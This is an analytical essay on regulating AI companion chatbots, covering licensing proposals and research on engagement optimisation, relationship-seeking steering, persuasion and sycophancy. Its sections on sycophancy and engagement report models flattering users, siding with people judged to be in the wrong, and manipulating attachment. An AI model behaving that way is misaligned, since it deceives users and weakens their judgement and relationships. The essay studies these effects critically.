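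The best-known proposals for licensing AI address the same concern as capability tiers. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) suggested that governments might require a licence to develop or deploy the most capable models, along with safety standards and a duty to report to regulators. These rules would apply to models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers would have to assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model and monitor it afterwards.

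A licence based on training compute would miss a companion app built on a small model. It could also miss one built on a licensed model, because the model's developer would get the licence before anyone had written the companion's persona, and the app provider would never have to apply. The developer couldn't easily avoid the scheme by marketing the model differently, since training compute doesn't depend on marketing.

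Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a wider framework in September 2023. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Applicants would have to show that they test their models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The licence for high-risk uses could cover companion chatbots if lawmakers named companionship as one of those uses. The senators also wanted strict limits on generative AI involving children, which would not depend on model size.

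### Medical devices and wellness products

The United States already has an approval system that could apply to some of these chatbots. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The maker must usually show that the product is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Brenner notes that such digital treatments have needed a prescription from a licensed clinician.

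On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The committee considered what evidence the maker of a chatbot for patients with depression should provide before selling it, how the maker should monitor it afterwards, and how the answers would change if people could get it without a prescription or if the patients were children. These questions also make sense for companion chatbots, but the committee was discussing products that claim to treat an illness.

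Most companions are marketed without any such claim. Federal law does not count software as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with treating a disease, and the FDA generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. An app marketed as a treatment for an anxiety disorder is a device. The same app may escape review if it is marketed as a way to relax, and a virtual boyfriend marketed with no mention of health is even less likely to be reviewed. Of the triggers considered here, this one is the easiest for a company to avoid by changing how it describes its product.

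It can also put the more careful company at a disadvantage. Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose makers had studied its effects for years, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the app closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. ChatGPT needed no authorisation to hold similar conversations, because OpenAI didn't sell it as a treatment.

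Approval could also slow down repairs. Within weeks, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to emotional reliance, and a regulator that had to approve every new version might have kept the worse one in use for longer. The FDA partly solves this problem by letting device makers agree with it in advance on the kinds of changes they may make without a new application. That works if the maker can predict what it will need to change, but developers have sometimes learned only after release that they needed to fix sycophancy.

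### North Carolina's bills to license health chatbots

North Carolina's bill S624 would use a broader trigger. According to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026), any chatbot that "deals substantially with health information" would need a licence from the state's Department of Justice, whether or not its maker claimed to treat anyone. The definition of a chatbot in the North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act Regulating Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Licensing, Safety, and Privacy* covers any generative AI system that people can use through something resembling conversation, so the reference to health information is almost the only limit on the law's scope.

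An applicant would have to describe the chatbot's technical architecture, data security and privacy practices. The summary by UNC School of Government also lists quality control and testing procedures and proof of insurance, and states that the department would judge applications on six criteria. Much of this concerns data protection, but an app could protect its users' data and still make them dependent. The part more relevant to relational harm is a "duty of loyalty", under which chatbots would have to put users' best interests first. This resembles the duty of care that Fraser and colleagues propose.

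S624's sponsors introduced it in March 2025, and the state Senate sent it to the rules committee the next day (BillTrack50, 2025). It was still in committee a year later. A successor bill with the same title followed in April 2026 and was in committee by May. Its licensing rules would start in January 2027, and its definition of health information includes data about users' mental health (BillTrack50, 2026).

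Under that definition, a companion would probably need a licence. Users tell companions about their panic attacks, drinking and sleepless nights, and these conversations seem to be a substantial part of the service. The same argument could apply to ChatGPT, so a state legal department might have to review most popular chatbots. To avoid needing a licence, a provider could dispute the meaning of "substantially", or it could tell its chatbot to change the subject whenever health came up, which would be dangerous for a user who had just mentioned suicide.

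### Chatbots that pose as therapists

Other laws draw on the licensing of human professionals. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed person is providing the care.

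A New York bill, S7263, would go further by covering the advice itself. According to Hooper Lundy's *New York Proposed Bill Would Ban AI Chatbots* (2026), it would bar chatbots from giving information or advice that breaks the state's professional licensing laws, and would let users sue for damages and legal fees. Busch's *Bill calls for banning AI from giving dental, medical advice*, written after a state Senate committee had passed the bill, describes it as aimed at chatbots that imitate licensed professionals.

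These laws require a company to keep its chatbot from claiming a status that only a human can hold. There is no permission to apply for and no test that would give a chatbot that status. The laws address a real danger, because a user may follow bad advice more readily if she thinks it comes from a psychologist. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, at least for titles, since an investigator can ask the chatbot whether it has a licence.

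But a companion can become someone's only confidant without claiming a professional title. One that says "I'm not a therapist, but I'm always here for you" would comply with a law about titles, and those words might attach a lonely person to it more firmly than a diagnosis would. Illinois still allows self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. New York's bill would be harder to avoid by relabelling, because it would depend on the substance of the advice. Yet most of what companions say to their users is affection, which isn't reserved for any profession.

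### The burden on small firms

An approval system costs a small firm a larger share of its income than it costs a large one. OpenAI can employ people to write safety reports, but a company with four employees may have to choose between writing the report and fixing its product, and North Carolina's insurance requirement could stop it from opening. If only the largest companies can afford a licence, users will have fewer alternatives when one of those companies makes its chatbot worse.

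Exempting firms with few users would solve this but make users somewhat less safe. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, an app with 100,000 users would have about 150 such people, and the rate is presumably higher on an app designed for attachment. Ten apps of about that size, each just below the threshold, could together have well over a thousand, and the rules would protect none of them. A company might also split one service into several brands to keep each below the threshold.

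China's approach of one assessment at launch and another at scale seems a reasonable compromise, provided the first is short. Even without a large staff, a new provider could show how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user, to someone saying goodbye, and to a user who says she is 12. A regulator could publish an automated test for any firm to run, much like the one De Freitas and his colleagues used for farewells. The longer assessment, with data on hours of use and complaints, would wait until the firm had enough users to produce the data and probably enough income to analyse it.

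A common test would also give regulators results to compare. Chinese officials don't seem to have all the standards they need for this yet, since Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Economic Information Daily that the authorities still had to develop standards to support the rules.

Regulators will be unable to reach some companion chatbots, whatever threshold they set. Latham & Watkins think China's rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, and an American state would have trouble stopping its residents from using a foreign website. Someone with a good computer can also download an open model and write the persona himself, leaving no provider to apply for a licence.

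## Whether relational harm grows with model capability

Regulators can't easily enforce rules on a companion that someone builds at home from an open model. This would matter little if only the most capable models could do relational harm, which is the assumption behind capability tiers.

Researchers can test part of the assumption that relational harm grows with model capability, because they have varied models' size, training and manner and observed how people responded. Most of their results concern proxies for harm, such as how long people use a chatbot, how attached they feel and how often it agrees with them.

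### Chai's experiments with small models

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how its researchers tried to get users to talk for longer and come back more often without using a bigger model. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). They fine-tuned it on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

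They then trained a second model, with only 124 million parameters, to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply without pressing the button for a different one. The labels came from users' own behaviour in 50 million partial conversations, rather than from human raters. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the best predicted score.

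Irvine and colleagues tested the system by splitting new users into groups of at least 10,000 and following them for 30 days. Retention on day 30 was 30.3% higher with the predictor than without it. This is a relative gain, so if 10 in 100 users came back that day without the predictor, about 13 in 100 would come back with it.

Lengthening conversations and bringing users back appear to be different effects, since the results depended on the predictor's target. When it predicted only whether the conversation would continue, conversations grew 23.6% longer and retention rose by 12.1%. When it predicted only whether users would reject the reply, conversations grew 3.6% longer and retention rose by 24.7%.

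Making the predictor ten times larger added 5 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using ten times more user data added about 11. Replacing the chatbot with a version of GPT-J that was the same size but fine-tuned differently lengthened conversations by about 17%.

A year later, Chai's researchers compared three small models with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they list at 175 billion parameters (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Blending Is All You Need*). Two of the small models had 6 billion parameters and one had 13 billion. The app picked one of the three at random for each reply, so each model continued a conversation that the others had partly written. Each small model on its own held users' attention less well than GPT-3.5, but the blend beat GPT-3.5 on both time spent and retention, with about a twentieth of the computation per reply.

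This was a large test on real users, though the paper gives the size of each group as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another. The test did not isolate the effect of model size. Chai had tuned its small models for conversation and screened their replies with a predictor like the one from 2023, and Lu and colleagues describe no such help for GPT-3.5. The larger model may also have answered more slowly, and Irvine and colleagues had found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. GPT-3.5 might well have won with the same tuning and screening. The experiments do establish that a company with plenty of user data could make small models at least as engaging as a much larger general-purpose one. All of these models are now long out of date, and a companion app can choose from far better small ones today.

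But people can use a chatbot heavily without being harmed by it. Chai's researchers measured time, return visits, rejected replies and star ratings. They didn't ask whether users felt better or worse, or whether they still saw their friends. Some of the users who came back on day 30 may have been dependent on the app, while others were presumably enjoying themselves, and retention figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

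### One model at five strengths

A British trial addresses this question more directly, because it measured attachment and wellbeing as well as enjoyment, and it changed a model's behaviour while leaving its abilities almost unchanged. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with steering vectors. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to those activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction.

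Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, by applying a steering vector at different doses. The vector pushed the model towards seeking a relationship, which meant joking, showing simulated emotion, claiming lived experience, confiding in the user and taking an interest in them. Adding the whole vector (a dose of +1) gave the warmest version, and subtracting it (−1) gave the coldest and most formal. At 0 the model behaved as usual. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose and the replies stayed about equally coherent.

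The main trial involved 2,028 British adults, whose answers also produced the AI Security Institute's figures on emotional use. The researchers randomly assigned which version of the model each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

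At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The gap in attachment widened over the month. Users of the warmer versions reported more sadness when each week's conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. But their feeling that the chatbot understood them, which had been one of its main attractions, declined.

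Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction. This is a good reason to distrust engagement as a measure, because someone who tracked only how engaging users found the chatbot would have concluded that its hold on them was weakening.

Attachment, enjoyment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the emotional display seems to have put people off. Evaluators usually test for dangerous capabilities by drawing out the most extreme behaviour they can, but here the most extreme version would have understated the risk. Ordinary products may be closer to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models and estimated that the median one released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of 0.28.

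The effects on wellbeing were much smaller. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people in a separate study who had chatted only once, so the daily conversations may have failed to improve their emotional health rather than harmed it, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

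Averages can hide a vulnerable minority, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version rather than a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When the relationship-seeking version was combined with personal conversations, as it would be in a companion app, there was about one extra case for every 11 people. This is a warning sign, not proof, of emotional dependence, since the trial found no damage to wellbeing on average. But participants used the chatbot for only ten minutes a day for a month, which is little compared with heavy companion use.

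The trial shows that a company can increase attachment by changing a model's manner alone. It can't show that capability is irrelevant, because every participant talked to essentially the same model. A more capable model might have produced stronger attachment at the same dose.

### Sycophancy in small and large models

Sycophancy would fit capability tiers better if it reliably grew with model size, and early work suggested that it might. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to want. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined whether five AI assistants echoed users' views, gave way on matters of fact or copied users' mistakes.

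Several newer results instead suggest that larger models are less sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models are less likely to drop a correct answer when the user disagrees, although users' opinions swayed every model tested. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.96) between size and sycophancy among small models that judge images.

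Size is still a poor guide to any particular model. *SyPS* (2026) measured how strongly social cues in a prompt affect a model's answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion differed widely. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) compared five models from the Chinese Qwen family and found that resistance to sycophancy generally rose with size. But two of them, from different generations, had 4 billion parameters each, and the newer one scored about half as high as the older (6.4 against 13.1).

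In some tests, though, larger or more capable models were more sycophantic. In *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025), most of the models that handle both images and text became more sycophantic overall as their size increased. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models 100 hard maths problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint in eight cases and the much weaker GPT-3.5 in none. The paper's explanation is that building a plausible path to a wrong answer takes some skill. On easier questions, where GPT-3.5 could do this, it gave way 24% to 32% of the time.

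Most of these tests have right answers, which limits what they reveal about companionship. A larger model may stick to its answer on a maths problem simply because it knows the solution. It has no known answer to rely on when a user asks whether her sister has always been jealous of her. *Claim Framing* and the maths results may therefore be a fair guide to how a chatbot treats a false belief about the world, but a worse guide to how it treats a grievance.

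*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is closer to that kind of conversation. It counted the supporting and opposing considerations that models offered people, and every model offered more support than opposition. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 there has been no significant trend, even though models have become much more capable. If capability alone raised or lowered sycophancy, a trend should have appeared by now, unless developers' countermeasures cancelled it out.

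Training is a more likely source of relational harm than capability. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model became more sycophantic as it trained on more pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the fully trained model, but the researchers could discard over 70% of the full dataset without reducing sycophancy. The tendency seems to be spread across the data, so a developer can't remove it by deleting a few bad examples. The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of this training method, not an accidental side effect. Both small and large companies use such methods.

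### How much persuasion owes to scale

The cleanest comparisons of model scale with later training come from research on political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move them towards a set position, and the researchers compared their views afterwards with those of a control group. These AI Security Institute experiments found that both model size and later training affected how persuasive the models were.

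Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.59 percentage points more attitude change. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two releases of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial phase. The March 2025 release changed attitudes by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 release. Based on the trend across models, getting the same improvement from scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute.

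The researchers made a small model more persuasive with a method similar to Chai's. They trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's view, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies, and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. The method added much less to models that large companies had already trained heavily, about 0.6 points on average.

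Hackenburg and colleagues put the training compute of Llama-3.1-8B at about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. They put Llama 3 70B, a close relative of the model in Kirk's trial, at 6.3 × 10^24, which is also below the threshold. The threshold would therefore not have covered Llama-3.1-8B, which matched GPT-4o, and very probably not the model in Kirk's trial, which made people sad to say goodbye to it.

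Scale still matters over a long enough range. The largest model in these experiments had roughly 60,000 times the compute of the smallest, and the overall trend links that difference to a gain of 7 to 8 points, more than any of the training methods added. Plausibly, a model needs a certain amount of capability to be persuasive at all, and beyond that level a company's choices matter more than further growth. If the same is true of companionship, most chatbots on the market passed that level some time ago. But persuasion in these experiments worked mainly through packing in factual claims, and most people form friendships in other ways, so the finding may not apply to companionship.

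### GPT-4o and its successors

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with the more capable GPT-5. Users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn its April 2025 update for being too sycophantic. If relational harm grew with capability, GPT-5 should have caused more of it than GPT-4o.

GPT-5 appears to have been better than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports meaningful improvements in emotional reliance and sycophancy, and over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. After the October update, according to OpenAI, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers on emotional reliance, 39% fewer on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm.

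The update's improvement is hard to attribute to greater capability. According to OpenAI, the default model's score for emotional reliance nearly doubled between August and October, while its accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44% and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. However, one factual test doesn't measure everything a model can do.

A later set of scores separates the two influences a little further. It covers GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and the faster default version, Instant. On emotional reliance, OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking 81.2%, the August Instant model 68.8% and the October Instant model 98.6%. Reasoning may have helped, but retraining Instant helped more. OpenAI first published the August model's score as 50.7%, so small differences between these scores are unreliable.

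Crossing a capability threshold has had no consistent effect either. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in the Instant series that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 96.3% of the model's messages in simulated conversations about emotional reliance met the company's policy, compared with 99.5% for its predecessor, a drop that was not statistically significant. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kind of test.

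Scores on OpenAI's tests can also differ from behaviour in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on prepared conversations about emotional reliance but clearly better in early measurements of live use. The scores are good evidence that a company can change this behaviour quickly at roughly constant capability, but much weaker evidence of how many people became dependent on GPT-4o or later models.

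### What greater capability could add

Even if most of these results are right, there is still a case for expecting relational harm to grow with capability. Users would find it hard to love a companion that forgets their mother has died or contradicts itself twice in an evening. More capable models can remember more, keep a consistent character for longer, speak in a natural voice and notice changes of mood. They may also be more dangerous when they go wrong. The maths experiment suggests that a stronger model can construct a better argument for a false conclusion, and *Claim Framing* found that larger models tended to become more confident even when they abandoned a correct answer. A model that defends a user's delusion fluently and confidently could do more damage than one that does so clumsily.

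Models have become both more capable and warmer over time. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking among the 100 leading models rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale (1 to 10) between 2023 and 2025. But this trend is by release date, and over those years companies also changed how they trained their models and learned what users liked. The trend fits the view that companies chose to make chatbots friendlier at least as well as it fits the view that more capable models become friendlier on their own.

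Memory has had less effect in experiments than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that information about the user added less than half a point to persuasion. In Kirk's trial, participants easily noticed when the model could draw on their earlier chats, but this had little effect on attachment and made the chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend. Among participants whose chatbot had no access to past conversations, the warmer versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. A warm manner can apparently provide some of what memory is supposed to, and it is much easier to build.

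The weak results for personalisation are not settled, because four weeks may be too little time for shared history to matter. A chatbot that recalls a divorce, a new job and a father's illness over three years might foster an attachment that no month-long trial could detect. Neither experiment varied voice, either.

More capable models also respond better to a crisis, which reduces total harm. OpenAI reported in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better, and it planned to send conversations that show acute distress to one of them. OpenAI found large gains from Astra on conversations where only small cues reveal the danger. Astra also scored 64.7 points on a test of professional medical questions, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8 for GPT-5.5.

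OpenAI had also trained Astra specifically to respond well to people in distress, so general ability doesn't fully explain the result. But a model that understands people better is probably also better at noticing when someone is in trouble, which makes it both a more attractive confidant and a safer one in an emergency. This is a deeper problem for capability tiers than a weak correlation between capability and harm would be. More ability makes a model more dangerous where bioweapons are concerned, all else equal, but a more capable companion may lead more people to become attached while making each attachment less likely to end in disaster.

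### An illustrative calculation

A simple model helps to show how these influences combine. Let the expected number of serious harms in a year be

*H* = *U* × *s* × *p*

where *U* is the number of users, *s* is the share of them who are heavily exposed, and *p* is the added probability that a heavily exposed user comes to serious harm because of the chatbot. The word "added" is important. Lonely or depressed people are more likely than others to seek out a companion, and some of them would have come to harm without one.

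The numbers in this example are illustrative, and only one is based on real data. Suppose a companion app runs on a small tuned model and has 5 million users. The company designed the app for long nightly conversations, so a tenth of its users are heavily exposed, and 1 in 1,000 of these comes to serious harm. Suppose also that a general-purpose chatbot runs on a frontier model and has 500 million users. Far fewer of them treat it as a companion, so we assume 0.15% are heavily exposed, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. The chatbot also handles crises better, so 1 in 5,000 of its heavily exposed users comes to serious harm.

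| Assumptions | Small tuned companion | Frontier chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 million × 10% × 1/1,000 = 500 | 500 million × 0.15% × 1/5,000 = 150 |
| Memory and voice raise the frontier chatbot's heavily exposed share to 1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| A bad update makes serious harm on the frontier chatbot five times as likely | 500 | 750 |
| The companion app has only 500,000 users | 50 | 150 |

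In the starting case, the small model has a hundredth of the frontier model's users but causes more than three times as much harm, so a tier based on capability would put the safeguards on the wrong product. Each of the other rows changes one assumption, and in each the frontier model causes more harm.

The rows have different implications for tiers. If memory and voice draw many more people into heavy use, capability is part of the cause, and a threshold that tracked those features could be useful. The bad update reverses the order with no change in capability, so only a test of behaviour would catch it. In the last row, the frontier chatbot does more harm because the other product has few users, so a rule based on the number of users would identify the frontier chatbot more directly than one based on what its model can do.

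A regulator might also care about the average user's risk, which in every row is higher for the companion app than for the frontier chatbot. Someone choosing an app for a 15-year-old would care about that number, while a health ministry might care more about total harm.

In the starting case, the frontier chatbot has 750,000 heavily exposed users and the companion app has 500,000, so the companion does more total harm only if *p* is more than 1.5 times as high for it. In the example, it is five times as high. In JCOTS's figures for simulated adolescents in health emergencies, companions failed about four times as often as general-purpose chatbots, which makes a large ratio believable. But the test measured replies to simulated teenagers rather than injuries to real ones, and most heavy users never have such an emergency. The ranking depends on how often heavy use of each product causes serious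 harm, which the test's failure rates don't measure.

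## What studies show about companion use, sycophancy and vulnerable users

The added probability of harm, *p*, is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how a heavy user would have fared without the chatbot. Randomised trials come closest to showing this. They assign people to chatbots at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a later difference in loneliness is probably due to the chatbot. Trials so far have mostly found small effects or none. The more worrying findings come from surveys, where researchers can't easily tell whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots.

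### Trials of daily use

The best-known trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

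Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. (Fang and colleagues reported some significant differences in the first version of the paper, but not in the revised one.) People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. This second finding is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because nobody assigned people their hours of use. A miserable second week, for example, could have made a participant both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. The MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* advises against generalising from the results.

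In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days or, as a control, to play word games. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

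Kirk's month-long trial found no effect of a warmer chatbot on average wellbeing, although it was about eleven times larger and so much more likely to detect one. A few minutes a day with a chatbot is therefore fairly unlikely to make a typical adult much lonelier within a month. The trials provide little evidence about people who have talked to a companion for four hours a night for months.

### How flattery affects judgement

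Sycophancy has clearer effects, at least in the short term. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also took the user's side in 51% of disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

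Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. The sycophantic replies made them 62% and 43% more convinced that they were in the right, and 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. These live conversations are closest to ordinary use, and in them the sycophantic chatbot made people 25% more convinced and 10% less willing, changes of about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale.

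In the two experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's title includes the word "dependence", but a stated wish to return after one conversation is much weaker than dependence. The researchers also did not check whether anyone later apologised.

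Flattery worked equally well whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI, and whether its tone was warm or machine-like. The AI disclosures that state laws require therefore probably won't protect users from flattering advice, and requiring a chatbot to sound less human could leave its sycophancy unchanged.

In the imagined disputes, the alternative to flattery was a reply that sided against the participant, so part of the effect may come from the lack of criticism rather than from the praise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this by adding a neutral chatbot that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In their three-week main study, they assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations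 about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their preference for advice from friends and family over the AI's was also weaker, by 0.37 points. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. For satisfaction, this means a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if sycophancy made no difference.

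The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. People in the neutral group felt clearly more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but in the sycophantic group that difference had almost disappeared. Ibrahim and colleagues think participants had started to judge their friends by the chatbot's standard. This explanation is plausible, but social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage.

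In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they didn't say its advice was more useful. JCOTS proposes letting adults turn on more intimacy. If companies bundled flattery with that setting, many users would presumably choose both.

All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers changed their manner mainly through instructions.

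### Evidence that companions help

Julian De Freitas, who studied companions' manipulative farewells, has also produced some of the best evidence in favour of companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points among those who used the companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

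The companion group had only 54 people and the human group 46. The researchers had excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but the results held when they put those people back. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which is very weak by current standards, so the benefit, like the harm, doesn't seem to require an advanced model.

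In a follow-up with more than 1,000 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot consistently reduced loneliness over a week of daily use. The dropout rate was higher in the companion group (23%) than in the control group (14%), which could have exaggerated the benefit if the dropouts were the people the chatbot didn't help. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including an analysis that kept the dropouts in. Further experiments suggested that the chatbot helped mainly by making people feel heard.

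A longer trial was less encouraging. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared daily chats with a very supportive chatbot to daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that only texting with the peer reduced loneliness over time. *Can chatbots cure loneliness*, from the newsletter selfctrl, describes the trial as a two-week experiment with first-year students. New students are surrounded by people they could befriend, so texting a peer may help them more than it would help a housebound 70-year-old.

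These results are compatible. A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for an evening without changing the circumstances that make them lonely, and the relief may wear off before researchers measure loneliness at the end of a study. That would also explain why users sincerely say companions help them while longer trials show little improvement.

Chatbots designed as therapy have done better. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that people with diagnosed mental health disorders who used an app called Therabot had 51% fewer symptoms of depression and 31% fewer of anxiety after eight weeks. Concerns about body image and weight fell by 19%. People with a diagnosis often improve somewhat without treatment, so the app probably caused only part of these improvements.

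Therabot's success is poor evidence in favor of companions like Replika, because Therabot is meant to treat an illness rather than to keep a conversation going. The Dartmouth team has worked on it with psychologists and psychiatrists since 2019. The trial does suggest that talking to software about painful things isn't harmful in itself.

### Surveys and donated conversations

Surveys can include people whose habits a trial would not reproduce. Researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed more than 1,100 Character.AI users and found that those who used the chatbots for companionship tended to report lower wellbeing. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports a correlation of −0.47 for people who gave companionship as their main reason (−1 would be a perfect negative correlation). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026)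 highlights users with few social ties who sought emotional support from a companion.

Some participants also shared their chat logs, which showed far more companionship use than people had reported in the survey. In the logs, 93% of users had at least one companion-like conversation. If users of other chatbots also underreport companionship use, surveys that ask people whether they use AI for companionship, as Pew's does, may underestimate how many do.

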